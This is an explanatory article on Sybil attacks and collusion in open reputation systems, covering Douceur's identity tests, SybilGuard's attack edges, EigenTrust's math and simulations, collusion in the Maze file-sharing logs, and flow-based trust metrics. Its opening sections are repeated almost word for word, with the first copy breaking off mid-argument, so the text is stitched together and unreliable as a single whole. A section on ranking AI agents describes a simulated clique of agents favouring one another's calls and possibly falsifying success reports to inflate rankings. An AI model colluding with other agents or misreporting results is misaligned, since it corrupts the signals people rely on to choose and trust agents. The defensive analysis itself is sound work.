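# Sybil attacks and collusion in open reputation and trust systems

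## What Sybil attacks and collusion are, and why open systems cannot rule them out

Suppose a seller on an online marketplace opens fifty buyer accounts and writes a glowing review of her own shop from each. Shoppers think the reviews come from fifty different customers, and the marketplace counts them that way because it can only count accounts, and an account doesn't show who controls it. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants to outvote, outrank or deceive the others. Each of her fifty accounts is a Sybil identity. If she had instead offered fifty real customers a discount in return for praise, the reviews would be just as worthless, but the attack would be collusion, which is coordination between separate parties to distort ratings, votes or rankings.

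Sybil attacks and collusion both target reputation systems, which turn records of past behaviour or ratings into a signal of whom to trust. The seller's fifty votes can matter because few honest users vote on any one item. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Mohaisen and Kim (2013), puts the share of users who vote on even a very popular item in a recommender system at about 1%. On a marketplace with 5,000 honest users, that is about fifty honest votes, the same number as the seller's.

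The name "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 Microsoft Research paper *The Sybil Attack*. He credits Brian Zill with suggesting it, after F. R. Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*, about a patient with sixteen personalities. Members of the Cypherpunks mailing list had earlier called the same trick pseudospoofing, a term that never became as common.

Sybil attacks were hardly a problem in older computer networks. *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, a 2011 tutorial by Yu, describes an airline reservation system, which has a fixed set of machines and an administrator who adds each new one by hand. An open system lets anyone join. Putting a company in charge does not by itself solve the problem. Amazon runs its product ratings centrally, but to tie each account to one person it would need private details, such as credit card numbers, that many users would rather not share.

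### The trust graph and its attack edges

Many defences start from a trust graph, in which nodes are identities and edges record vouching, friendship, ratings or payments. The genuine participants and the edges among them form the honest region, and the identities the attacker controls form the Sybil region. Edges between the two regions are called attack edges.

The distinction matters because an attacker can create nodes much more easily than attack edges. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) uses a graph in which an edge represents trust between two people who know each other outside the system. The attacker can create as many accounts as she likes, but to gain another attack edge she has to fool another honest person, who is then linked to only one of her accounts. Adding fake accounts therefore does not increase the number of attack edges.

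An attacker can link fake accounts to one another at will, so a thousand fakes can be as densely connected as a thousand honest people with about ten friends each. If only three links join the two groups, removing those three disconnects all thousand fakes from the honest people. Yu measures this with a quotient, the number of links cut divided by the number of nodes the cut disconnects, which here is 3/1,000, or 0.003. Ordinary social groups are harder to disconnect. In a 500-person group where only one in ten members has a friend outside, and each of those has just one, the quotient is already 0.1.

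If three hundred attack edges cross the gap instead of three, the quotient rises to 0.3, and the fake half is connected to the rest about as firmly as a real community would be. A method that looks only at the shape of the graph can then no longer distinguish the fake half from a real community. Such methods also miss some fakes even when attack edges are few. In a fast-mixing network (one where a random walk soon loses all trace of where it began), an attacker can always attach some constant number of fakes per attack edge without making the graph look abnormal. If that number were three, for example, three attack edges would hide nine fakes and three hundred would hide nine hundred.

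The two halves of the graph look alike, so counting edges cannot show which half is honest, even when the gap between them is obvious. Someone has to supply a trust seed, an identity assumed to be genuine, as a starting point.

### What participants can find out for themselves

Douceur's paper predates these graph methods and addresses the more basic question of whether participants in a network can establish, without help from an authority, that two identities belong to different parties.

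Douceur's model consists of entities, each connected by one pipe to a shared cloud that carries broadcast messages. Entities can observe each other only through these messages. An identity is something persistent that an entity presents, such as a short fingerprint of a cryptographic key. A key can prove that two messages come from the same party, but not that two keys have different owners. Douceur noted that most earlier research on electronic identity had concentrated on persistence and forgery and had not addressed distinctness. Correct entities present one identity each, while faulty ones present as many as they can. The model favours the defender because every message arrives within a bounded time and nobody can jam the network, so a defence that fails in the model is unlikely to work on the real internet.

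Without a trusted agency, an entity can test newcomers itself or take the word of those it has already accepted. The only way to test two identities directly is to set a task that one party could not do alone, and Douceur described such a task for each of three resources:

- Communication: broadcast a request for identities and accept only the replies that arrive within a short interval.
- Storage: give each identity a large block of unique data that it cannot compress, then ask for small excerpts to check that it still holds the whole.
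- Computation: send each identity a random number and demand, within a time limit, two further values which, joined to that number and run through a hash function (a one-way scrambling of data), give a result ending in a set number of zeros. Finding them takes many attempts, and checking them takes one.

Unequal resources weaken all of these tests. The task has to be light enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with sixteen times that machine's power can pass as sixteen participants. The tester also has to test every identity at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can do the work for one fake identity, free the machine, and repeat the process for the next, without limit. Storage tests partly solve this problem because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data indefinitely, but the test data then fills most of each participant's disk for as long as the participant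 stays. Douceur suggested making the test data something worth storing.

Vouching seems to require fewer resources than testing each identity directly. If an entity accepts any identity that, say, five accepted identities vouch for, five attackers can together admit an unlimited number of fakes. A single attacker with six times the minimum resources can do the same by passing the direct test five times and having those five identities vouch for the rest.

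Vouching also has a timing problem, which I think is the most damaging of the four results because the attacker needs no special resources.

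## What Sybil attacks and collusion are, and why open systems cannot rule them out

Suppose a seller on an online marketplace opens fifty buyer accounts and writes a glowing review of her own shop from each. Shoppers see reviews from what appear to be fifty different customers, and the marketplace counts fifty votes because it cannot tell who is behind each account. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants to outvote, outrank or deceive the others. Each of her fifty accounts is a Sybil identity. If she instead offered fifty real customers a discount in return for praise, the reviews would be just as worthless, but the attack would be collusion, which is coordination between separate parties to distort ratings, votes or rankings.

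The target in both cases is a reputation system, meaning any system that turns records of past behaviour or ratings into a signal of whom to trust. The seller's fifty votes can matter because few users vote on any one item. *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013), a survey of the field, puts the share of users who vote on even a very popular item in a recommender system at about 1%. On a marketplace with 5,000 honest users, that makes fifty honest votes, the same number as the seller's.

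The name "Sybil attack" comes from Douceur's 2002 Microsoft Research paper, *The Sybil Attack*. He credits Brian Zill with suggesting it, after F. R. Schreiber's 1973 book *Sybil*, about a patient with sixteen personalities. An older term for the same attack, "pseudospoofing", came from the Cypherpunks mailing list but never became as common.

Sybil attacks were hardly a problem in older computer networks. Yu's 2011 tutorial, *Sybil Defenses via Social Networks*, points out that an airline reservation system has a fixed set of machines, and an administrator adds each new one by hand. An open system lets anyone join. Central control does not prevent Sybil attacks by itself. Amazon runs its product ratings centrally, but it would need private details that many users would rather not share, such as credit card numbers, to tie each account to one person.

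### The trust graph and its attack edges

Many defences start from a trust graph, a network whose nodes are identities and whose edges record vouching, friendship, ratings or payments. The genuine participants and the edges among them form the honest region, and the identities the attacker controls form the Sybil region. An attack edge joins a genuine participant to one of the attacker's identities.

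*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) uses a graph in which an edge joins two people who know and trust each other outside the system. An attacker can easily create more fake accounts, but to gain another attack edge, a link between an honest person and a fake account, she has to fool another honest person. That person is then linked to only one of her accounts, so creating more accounts does not increase the number of attack edges.

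In a hypothetical social network, a thousand honest people are each linked to about ten friends, and a thousand fake accounts are linked to one another just as densely, since an attacker can create links among fakes freely. Only three links connect the two groups, so cutting them disconnects a thousand nodes. Yu measures this with a quotient, the number of links cut divided by the number of nodes disconnected, which here is 3/1,000, or 0.003. Ordinary social groups are harder to separate. If only one in ten members of a 500-person group has a single friend outside it, the quotient is 0.1.

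With three hundred attack edges between the two halves, the quotient rises to 0.3, and the fake half is connected to the rest about as firmly as a real community would be. A method that looks only at the graph's structure then has little evidence for telling them apart. Such methods must also let through some minimum number of fakes. In a fast-mixing network (one where the endpoint of a short random walk is nearly independent of its starting point), an attacker can always attach some constant number of fakes per attack edge without making the graph look abnormal. If, for example, that constant were three, an attacker with three hundred attack edges could hide nine hundred fakes, compared with nine for an attacker with three edges.

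Even when there is an obvious gap between the two halves of the graph, counting edges cannot reveal which half is honest, because the halves look alike. Someone has to supply a trust seed, an identity assumed to be genuine, as a starting point.

### What participants can find out for themselves

Douceur's paper predates these graph methods and is about the more basic question of whether participants in a network can establish, without an authority's help, that two identities belong to different parties.

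Douceur's model consists of entities that can observe each other only through messages, which each entity sends and receives through a single pipe to a shared broadcast cloud. An identity is something persistent that an entity presents, such as a short fingerprint of a cryptographic key. The key can prove that two messages came from the same party, but not that two keys have different owners. Douceur noted that most earlier research on electronic identity had concentrated on persistence and forgery rather than distinctness. Correct entities present one identity each, while faulty ones present as many as they can. The model's assumptions favour the defender, since every message arrives within a bounded time and nobody can jam the network. A defence that fails under these conditions is therefore unlikely to work on the real internet.

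Without a trusted agency, an entity can test newcomers itself or take the word of those it has already accepted. The only direct test is a task that one party could not do alone, and Douceur described such a task for each of three resources:

- Communication: broadcast a request for identities and accept only the replies that arrive within a short interval.
- Storage: give each identity a large block of unique data that it cannot compress, then ask for small excerpts to check that it still holds the whole.
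- Computation: send each identity a random number and demand, within a time limit, two further values which, joined to that number and run through a hash function (a one-way scrambling of data), give a result ending in a set number of zeros. Finding them takes many attempts, and checking them takes one.

All of these tests are weakened by unequal resources. The task has to be light enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with sixteen times that machine's power can pass as sixteen participants. The tests also have to reach every identity at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can do the work for one fake identity, then reuse the machine for the next, without limit. Storage tests partly avoid the need for simultaneous testing because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data indefinitely, but then the test data fills most of each participant's disk for as long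 as the participant stays.

Attackers can also exploit vouching, which seems to take less effort than testing every identity directly. If an entity accepts any identity that, say, five accepted identities vouch for, five attackers working together can admit an unlimited number of fakes. A single attacker with five times the minimum resources can do the same by passing the direct test five times and having those five identities vouch for the rest.

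Timing is also a problem here, and this is perhaps the most damaging result, because the attacker needs only the weakest machine on the network. Suppose a thousand honest entities run their tests at different times, and an identity is accepted once ten of them vouch for it. The attacker visits them in groups of ten and presents a different identity to each group. She ends up with a hundred identities, each sincerely vouched for by ten honest participants. If the system could survive a third of its identities being faulty, it can now survive only one in three hundred of its entities being faulty.

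The proofs take a few lines each, and Douceur called them nearly trivial. They still allow a defence without an authority to work under three conditions: all participants must have nearly the same resources, all must test all identities at once, and the number of vouchers required must exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur's claim that no large network can meet these conditions is a judgement about practice. It is hard to dispute for networks like the internet, though a small cluster of identical machines might well meet the conditions.

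It also shows that some designers were relying on authorities without noticing. CFS, a cooperative storage system, identified its nodes partly by their internet addresses, and so relied on ICANN, the body that oversees how those addresses are assigned. A proposed privacy extension to the addressing standard would have removed much of the protection this gave, without any change to CFS itself.

### Ways to game a reputation system

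How an attacker uses her identities depends on the scoring rules. Ballot stuffing means posting glowing reviews to inflate one's own reputation or a friend's. Bad-mouthing means unfairly criticizing a competitor. It can be profitable because a seller's sales drop sharply after the first negative rating, according to eBay data cited in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026). One person with many accounts can do either, as can a group of people working together. *Mechanisms for Coping with Unfair Ratings and Discriminatory Behavior* (Dellarocas) considers conspiring buyers as well as sellers who vary the quality of their service from one buyer to another.

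Whitewashing means abandoning an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models* (Such, 2013) cites work on the same weakness under other names, such as the change of identities problem. Whitewashing needs only one account at a time, so a limit on simultaneous accounts does not stop it.

An attacker can also behave well until she has earned trust, and then betray it. Her ratings are accurate until she does. Yu and colleagues gave the example of a shared backup service, where throwing away someone's files does far more harm than storing them for a while did good. An attacker who doesn't want to wait can buy established identities or their endorsements, and Prost lists such purchases among current threats.

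### The price of cheap names

The possibility of whitewashing makes a community worse off even when nobody does it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates the minimum loss, using a model in which players are paired at random each round and choose whether to cooperate. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of any name, but players can take a new name for free, and those who do are indistinguishable from newcomers.

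When names are fixed, players can sustain cooperation with a mild rule, which is to cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule last time. The rule fails when new names are free, because a player can defect, collect the payoff of 2, and return under a new name as a newcomer, with whom others will cooperate. The players could instead threaten that everyone will defect forever after a single defection by anyone. In theory this sustains full cooperation, but in a large population someone will eventually defect by mistake or because they enjoy doing damage, and that ends cooperation for everyone.

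A system of dues can sustain cooperation. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who may defect against them some of the time, so a name with a good record becomes worth keeping. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does appreciably better when turnover is below 30% a round, the population is large and mistakes are rare. If α is the share of players replaced each round, average welfare is 1 − α/(2 − α) per round, compared with 1 if players could not change names. The loss is about 5% when a tenth of the players change each round and about 11% when a fifth do. The average player loses roughly half of one round's cooperation over an entire stay, which matters little if players stay for many rounds and a good deal more if most leave quickly. Dues work better than a low-stakes probation period because veterans gain part of what newcomers lose, while under probation no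 one does.

An entry fee would serve the same purpose as customary dues, but as an explicit rule. Where people differ in wealth, however, a fee high enough to deter the rich from cheating shuts out the poor. An intermediary that issued each person only one name would restore full cooperation, but it would also be the kind of trusted authority that open systems are meant to avoid.

The model leaves out much that would make the problem worse. In the model, histories are complete and true, so nobody posts a false rating, and each player uses one name at a time. Outside the model, the seller could pay dues on all fifty of her accounts at once and consider the fifty votes worth it.

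### Preventing, limiting, detecting

No defence can offer certainty, so defences differ in what they aim for. Some try to keep fake identities out entirely, through certification, proof of work (a computational puzzle each applicant must solve) or checks that each applicant is a different person. Weak versions mostly stop amateurs. Yu found in 2011 that a few dollars bought solutions to a thousand CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles meant to block bots, and that a limit of one account per internet address locks out people who share a connection.

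Other designs admit fake accounts but limit their influence, so that a thousand fakes have little more influence than a handful. Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, in *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses*, call this Sybil tolerance and distinguish it from Sybil detection, which aims to label individual accounts as fake. Which errors a system can tolerate depends on its aim. Yu observes that a backup service that wrongly distrusts a fifth of its honest members loses a fifth of its capacity but still works. A social platform that deleted a fifth of its honest users would not survive. Some systems can also tolerate missed fakes. A voting protocol that can withstand one faulty participant in three does not need to find every fake, because with a thousand honest members it can tolerate nearly five hundred fakes.

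### Why collusion survives a perfect identity check

Even if every account belonged to exactly one living person, collusion would still be possible. The seller would lose her fifty fake accounts, but the fifty customers who praised her for a discount would pass every identity check because they are who they claim to be. Douceur's tests would not exclude them either, since those tests establish only that parties are separate, which is true of colluders.

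The social graph is also less useful against collusion, because colluders have real friends and so may have more than a few links to everyone else. Yu and colleagues conceded that an attacker can always bribe or threaten honest users. When a user gives in, each of their friendships with honest users becomes an attack edge.

Paying people for honest reports is not enough either. *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* gives the example of a homeowner who hires a plumber with a 75% chance of doing good work. If the job goes well, she raises her estimate of the chance of good service to 87%; if it goes badly, she lowers it to 39%. A reputation site offers to pay for her report only if it matches another client's. If the other client is honest, she expects to earn the most by telling the truth, because an honest report of good work has an 87% chance of matching and an honest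 report of bad work has a 61% chance. But two real clients, using their real names, can agree beforehand to report good work whatever happens. Their reports always match, so on average they are paid more than clients who tell the truth.

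## Reputation scores that spread through a network, and how colluders inflate them

A marketplace could make the seller's fifty fake reviews nearly worthless by weighting each review by the reviewer's own reputation, since her fake accounts have none. But a reviewer's reputation depends on other people's ratings, whose weight depends on those people's reputations, and so on. A computer can solve this circular problem in a few rounds of arithmetic. Colluders can still exploit the circularity by praising only one another, which keeps trust circulating within their group.

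The best-known scheme of this kind is EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) described in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed it for peer-to-peer file-sharing networks, where users' machines, called peers, download files directly from one another. Attackers were flooding these networks with decoy files.

### From one peer's ratings to a score for everyone

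Suppose Ana has had eight good downloads and two bad ones from Ben, three good and one bad from Cara, and one good and four bad from Dan. EigenTrust subtracts bad from good, which gives 6, 2 and −3. It then replaces negative numbers with zero and divides each result by the total, so Ana's trust in the three is 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Every peer therefore has one unit of trust to give out, and an attacker gains nothing by rating her friends a million instead of 1. These steps also lose information, because Dan gets the same zero as a stranger, and Ana's scores show only that she prefers Ben to Cara, though both may be mediocre.

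Ana can judge Eve, whom she has never dealt with, by asking Ben and Cara and weighting their answers by her trust in them. If her trust is 0.75 in Ben and 0.25 in Cara, and they rate Eve 0.4 and 0.2, Ana's estimate is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.35. Repeating the step brings in friends of friends, then their friends. If C is the table of everyone's normalised ratings and t is the list of current scores, each round replaces t with Cᵀt. As long as the ratings connect the network well enough, every peer ends up with the same scores no matter whom it asked first, and the scores add up to 1.

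A random walk gives the same scores. A walker moves from peer to peer, choosing the next one with a probability equal to the current peer's trust in it, and a peer's score is the share of time the walker spends there. PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages, works the same way with links in place of ratings.

A walker who strays into a group whose members trust only one another would never get out. EigenTrust therefore adds a few pre-trusted peers, which serve as its trust seeds, and each round becomes

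t′ = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

where p divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers and a is a constant between 0 and 1. At each step the walker has a probability a of jumping back to a pre-trusted peer. The list p also fills in for any peer that trusts nobody. Kamvar and colleagues call the pre-trusted peers essential and suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers, because the scheme suffers if any of them belongs to a malicious group. EigenTrust thus still depends on an authority, though a small one.

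In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, EigenTrust's scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. Since a peer that calculated its own score could lie about it, EigenTrust uses a hash function to assign several other peers to calculate it, and takes the majority answer. A malicious group that made up more than 40% of the network could sway those votes, but Kamvar and colleagues thought a group that large was unlikely unless it came from a Sybil attack.

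### How much trust a closed group can hold

Suppose some colluders rate only one another, and none of them is pre-trusted. Honest peers, a few of whom have been fooled, give the group a share s of the trust they hand out. Let T be the group's total score, so everyone else holds 1 − T. In each round the group keeps (1 − a)T, because its members pass their trust only to each other, and it receives (1 − a)s(1 − T) from honest peers. Once the scores have settled, T is the same before and after a round:

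T = (1 − a)T + (1 − a)s(1 − T)

Subtracting (1 − a)T from both sides leaves aT = (1 − a)s(1 − T), and solving for T gives

T = (1 − a)s / (a + (1 − a)s)

With a = 0.15 and s = 0.01, this is 0.0085/0.1585, so the group holds about 5.4% of all trust. If its members had passed all their trust back to honest peers, it would hold about 0.8%. With a = 0, the group ends up with all the trust for any s above 0, because trust keeps arriving and never leaves.

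The formula does not depend on the number of identities in the group, so ten thousand fake accounts would share the same 5.4% as ten. To increase that share, the attacker has to raise s, which means getting real people to trust her accounts. A rating from a highly trusted peer adds more to s than one from a newcomer, because the trusted peer has more trust to pass on.

The line before the final formula also gives a limit on amplification. Its right-hand side is the trust arriving from outside in each round, so the group's total is that inflow divided by a. With a = 0.15, collusion can turn each unit of incoming trust into at most 6.7 units of score. Zhang, Goel and colleagues proved this limit for PageRank in *Making Eigenvector-Based Reputation Systems Robust to Collusion* (2004). To counter collusion, they compute the scores with several values of a and look for nodes whose scores rise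 steeply as a falls. In the example above, halving a from 0.15 to 0.075 roughly doubles the group's share, to 11%. They then give nodes with this steep rise their own, higher restart probability, so the walker leaves them sooner. This can also penalize an honest community whose members deal mostly with one another, because their scores can rise in the same way.

Raising a for everyone would also work, and a = 0.5 would cut the group's share to 1%. But the walker would then rarely get far from the pre-trusted peers, so the scores would contain little information about anyone else. *MeritRank* (2022) describes this trade-off for personalised PageRank, in which the walk restarts at a chosen node. The restarts limit Sybil attacks but make the scores less accurate. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) notes that personalised PageRank favours nodes near the trusted one, and that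 a graph as large as the web may need many trusted pages.

Scores also depend on where the walk restarts. In uniform PageRank it restarts at a random node, so every new account gets a share of the restarts, and an attacker can gain score just by creating nodes. If half of all accounts were fake, the group in the example would hold about 53% of the trust instead of 5.4%. Restarting only at chosen accounts prevents this. SybilRank, a method for ranking accounts on social platforms, also spreads trust from known accounts.

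### What simulated attackers gained

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on a small simulated network. Most simulations had about 60 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and attackers made up as much as 70% of all peers. The attackers connected to the best-connected peers and answered many search requests. Downloaders picked a source at random, with probability proportional to its score, because in a trial where they always picked the highest-scoring source, a single peer ended up serving almost every request it could answer. The system reserved one download in ten for peers with a score of zero, so that newcomers could earn a reputation.

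When attackers who always sent bad files and praised only one another made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Roughly half of the remaining bad downloads were mistakes by good peers, which were set to send a faulty file 5% of the time in the simulation. Without pre-trusted peers, forming a group greatly increased the attackers' scores, as the formula predicts for a = 0.

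Attackers did better when they earned some trust from honest peers. In a network with 53 honest peers and 20 attackers, the most damaging strategy was to send good files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads bad. Attackers did more damage per good upload when they split the work. Some, called "spies", sent only good files and passed the trust they earned to partners who sent only bad ones. For about 500 good uploads, a group with spies caused around 5,000 bad downloads, compared with about 2,500 when every attacker mixed good files with bad. Spies are also hard to catch, because nobody gets a bad file from them.

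An attacker can also exploit the one-in-ten allowance for newcomers by filling the pool of unknown peers with thousands of identities, using each to send one bad file and then discarding that identity. This can spoil nearly a tenth of all downloads, and real newcomers are so outnumbered that hardly anyone picks them. Kamvar and colleagues proposed making each new identity solve a CAPTCHA, but attackers can buy the solutions cheaply. EigenTrust also does nothing about a peer that sends a virus once in every hundred uploads, since the other ninety-nine keep its score high.

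Traupman (2007), in *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, disputed the claim that EigenTrust resists collusion. In his simulated marketplace, members of a group raised their scores by all giving each other top ratings, and a single attacker raised hers by exchanging links with her own Sybil identities. If she links to no one else, a random walk that reaches her account goes to a Sybil and comes straight back, so it visits her every second step until it restarts. With a restart probability of a = 0.15, that makes about 3.6 visits per arrival instead of one. An attacker who also rates real people needs more Sybils to outweigh those links. In Traupman's simulations, the gain grew with the number of Sybils. One raised the attacker's score measurably, and fifty Sybils more than doubled it.

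These results are compatible with those of Kamvar and colleagues. A peer that only sends bad files earns almost no trust from outside, so its score stays very low even when multiplied by 6.7. The attackers in Traupman's market had higher scores to begin with. Established participants are therefore more dangerous, and a corrupt pre-trusted participant is the most dangerous. Sybils created by a pre-trusted participant had reputations nine times as high, on average, as those created by anyone else, while the creator's own score fell by only about 5%. Choosing the pre-trusted participants carefully reduces the risk but cannot remove it, because they determine a single set of scores for all users, and Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric scoring rule is sybilproof.

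Traupman also found that EigenTrust scores grow with the number of transactions and don't reflect negative ratings. Even without collusion, a trader who cheats one customer in five but makes a thousand sales can easily outscore an honest trader who has made fifty.

### What colluders did on Maze

Maze, a file-sharing network run by researchers at Peking University, provides evidence from real users. Its central server recorded every transfer, so Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2007) could study complete logs in *An Empirical Study of Collusion Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*. The logs covered about a month in early 2005, with more than 161,000 users, 32 million transfers and 437 terabytes of data.

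Maze gave users 1.5 points for each megabyte they uploaded, and points moved them up the download queue. Downloading took away 1 point per megabyte for the first 100 megabytes of a file, and the rate fell in steps to 0.1 beyond 800 megabytes. Two people who sent each other a 3-gigabyte film would each earn about 4,500 points and lose about 700. Users had voted for these generous terms to encourage sharing. New accounts started with 4,096 points. In *An Empirical Study of Free-Riding Behavior in the Maze P2P File-Sharing System*, Yang and Zhang found that the incentives generally worked but pushed more selfish users towards whitewashing.

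Lian and colleagues built four detectors, each looking for a different sign of point farming:

- Repeated content: one user, whom they call Alice, uploaded the same 3-gigabyte DVD image 29 times. Of about 4.5 million links between users, 890 carried more than five times as much traffic as unique data.
- Mutual uploads: among 28,000 pairs who had uploaded to each other, 73 exchanged more data with each other than they uploaded to everyone else.
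- Many accounts on one machine: some users uploaded mainly to accounts that shared a few computers, with up to seven accounts per machine. Most users' ratio was between one and two.
- Concentrated traffic: seven users had uploaded more than 50 gigabytes each and sent over 60% of it to a single machine. For ordinary users with about 10 gigabytes of uploads, the figure was around 10%.

Most of the group collusion was between pairs, and groups of three or more were rare. Partners usually had similar internet addresses, probably because they needed a fast connection to exchange gigabytes of data. The other common pattern was a star, in which one main account uploaded files to several others that spent their free starting points on them. Most of these other accounts lasted only a day or two. The owner had reason to keep the main account, even though starting again under a new name would have been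 simpler, because it had a friends list and a public standing, and Maze displayed the users with the most points.

Lian and colleagues count these stars as collusion, although a star run by one person is a Sybil attack. They could not reliably tell which accounts belonged to the same person, and they had no confessions to check their detectors against. One star of eight links surrounded Maze's biggest uploader, whom they judged probably innocent because his partners' addresses had little in common. The repetition detector worked only because nobody tried to evade it, since changing a single bit of a file would have defeated it.

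They then ran EigenTrust on the logs, treating each download as a vote for the uploader. They set a to 0.1 and chose ten well-known forum users as the pre-trusted peers. The 9,568 heaviest uploaders fell into two bands, with scores in the upper band about a thousand times higher for similar amounts of uploading. Some of the fourteen identified colluders were in the lower band, as hoped, but many were in the upper one.

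One of them, Larry, had sent 29 of his 29.7 gigabytes of uploads to colluding partners, but he had also sent 734 kilobytes to Ted, the innocent star and a pre-trusted peer. Ted downloaded very little, so this transfer made up 0.59% of his downloads and gave Larry the same share of Ted's trust. That raised Larry's score about eightfold and moved him from 1,905th place to 334th. Maze users chose sources mainly for the files they had, so even a pre-trusted user could endorse a colluder by accident, whereas a spammer may struggle to get a link from a highly ranked website.

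EigenTrust gave low scores to honest users at one university. A student called Wayne had served 722 accounts on 614 machines, most of them at his own university. The university had downloaded 5.6 terabytes from outside and uploaded only 172 gigabytes, so it gave away far more trust than it received. Wayne's score was low because his neighbours' scores were low. Colluders who download only from each other do not lose trust to outsiders.

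Lian and colleagues concluded that traffic concentration was a more robust addition to Maze's points than EigenTrust was. Traffic concentration flagged all fourteen colluders and cleared two honest local distributors like Wayne. However, the comparison is biased towards traffic concentration, because they had used it to find some of the fourteen.

### Ranking AI agents

Similar methods now appear in proposals for networks of AI agents, software systems that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) propose a version of EigenTrust with a separate reputation for each topic, so that an agent cannot earn trust on one kind of task and abuse it on another. They have tested it only in simulation.

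Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025), in *Internet 3.0*, propose AgentRank-UC, which ranks agents by usage and competence. The usage score spreads along records of which agents call which others. The competence score spreads along the same calls, weighted by how often they succeeded and by their quality, speed, cost and risk. AgentRank-UC computes each score with an iteration like EigenTrust's, then raises each to a chosen power and multiplies the results to produce the final ranking. An agent that does well on both scores therefore ranks above one that is popular but performs poorly, or one that performs well but is rarely used.

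AgentRank-UC was tested in a simulation, because no large network of agents had yet published the records it needs. The simulation included a clique of 5 to 10 agents that were mediocre at their tasks and preferred to call one another. Ranking by usage alone gave the clique the most weight, and its share grew over time. AgentRank-UC gave the clique substantially less weight, and its share declined after the first few rounds. Ranking by competence alone was hardly affected, so usage was the main weak point.

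Krishanamachari and Rajesh also prove a loose upper limit on how much usage score a clique can gain. If the walk restarts 15% of the time and the clique receives 5% of the restarts, the limit is about 86% of all usage score. Most of the simulations spread restarts evenly over all agents, so a clique that created more identities would raise its limit.

Their second proof shows that a clique cannot take over the combined ranking by making more calls, but it assumes that the extra calls leave the competence links unchanged. This assumption is doubtful because the formula for those links multiplies the number of calls by a measure of how well they went, then scales each caller's links to add up to one. An agent that calls only its partners therefore gives them all of its competence trust, even if half the calls fail. The simulated clique favoured its own members but also called outsiders, which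 may be why the competence ranking barely changed.

Members of a clique could also lie about results, because the calling agent reports whether a task succeeded. Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose signed reports, random audits of 1–5% of the links between agents, and optional confirmations from the agent that received the calls. A colluding partner would confirm any false report, so the defense would depend heavily on the audits. In the simulation, the clique reported truthfully because the program drew every outcome from the agent's actual competence.

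## Trust measured as flow from a chosen starting point

In EigenTrust, a closed group can multiply the trust it receives from outside. Flow-based methods prevent this by limiting how much trust each edge of the trust graph can carry. An account's score is the amount of trust that can reach it from a chosen starting point. An attacker can add as many edges as she likes among her own accounts, but trust reaches them only through edges that honest people have created.

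### The PGP web of trust

Some early work on this idea dealt with encryption keys. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, gives each user a public key, which other people use to encrypt messages to that user. Anyone can create a key and put Ana's name on it, so a sender needs evidence that a key is hers. PGP users provide this evidence by signing one another's keys, ideally after checking in person. The keys and signatures form a trust graph called the web of trust, in which an edge from Ben to Ana means Ben has signed Ana's key.

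Each user also tells the program whose signatures to rely on. By default, GnuPG, a free program that does the same job, accepts a key if one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people have signed it, and it follows chains of at most five signatures. One careless signer whom the user fully trusts is therefore enough to let in a false key.

This works for people the user can judge herself. But to accept a stranger's key, the software may have to rely on signers she has never heard of, and simple rules for doing so fail badly. If Ana's software accepts any key that a chain of signatures connects to her, a single careless signer anywhere can admit a forgery. Counting chains doesn't help much. Suppose Cara vouches for a false key, the attacker uses that key to vouch for fifty invented signers, and all fifty sign the forgery. Ana now finds fifty chains to the forgery, all of which depend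 on Cara's mistake.

### Maximum flow and minimum cut

A better rule gives every edge a limited capacity and measures the most trust that can reach the target, called the maximum flow. Suppose Ana trusts Ben up to 3 units and Cara up to 2. Ben and Cara each trust Dan up to 2. The dishonest seller has fooled Cara, so she also trusts the seller's account up to 1. Ana can send Dan 2 units through Ben and 2 through Cara, so the flow to Dan is 4. This is the maximum because the only two edges leading to Dan can carry at most 4 units in total.

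Those two edges form a cut, a set of edges whose removal separates the target from the starting point. All flow to the target must cross the cut, so the flow cannot exceed the cut's total capacity. By a standard theorem, the maximum flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. For the seller's account, the smallest cut is the single edge from Cara, and the maximum flow is 1.

Now the seller creates a thousand fake accounts, links each of them to all the others and gives every new edge a capacity of a million. Any flow from Ana to these accounts must still pass through the edge from Cara, which can carry only 1 unit, so no fake account can score more than 1. To get a higher score, the seller has to fool someone else or persuade Cara to trust her more.

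But the result depends on how the rule uses the flow. If Ana measures the flow to each account separately, all thousand fakes score 1, because measuring the flow to one doesn't use up the capacity available to the next. If she sends out her trust once and the accounts share it, the fakes get 1 unit in total.

### How much any such rule can resist

Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, worked out how well any rule that uses only the shape of the graph could resist two kinds of attack. In a node attack, the attacker steals a signer's secret key and can sign anything with it. In an edge attack, she only tricks a signer into vouching for one of her keys as a trustworthy signer. In both cases, they assumed that she could also stop genuine signatures from reaching the user.

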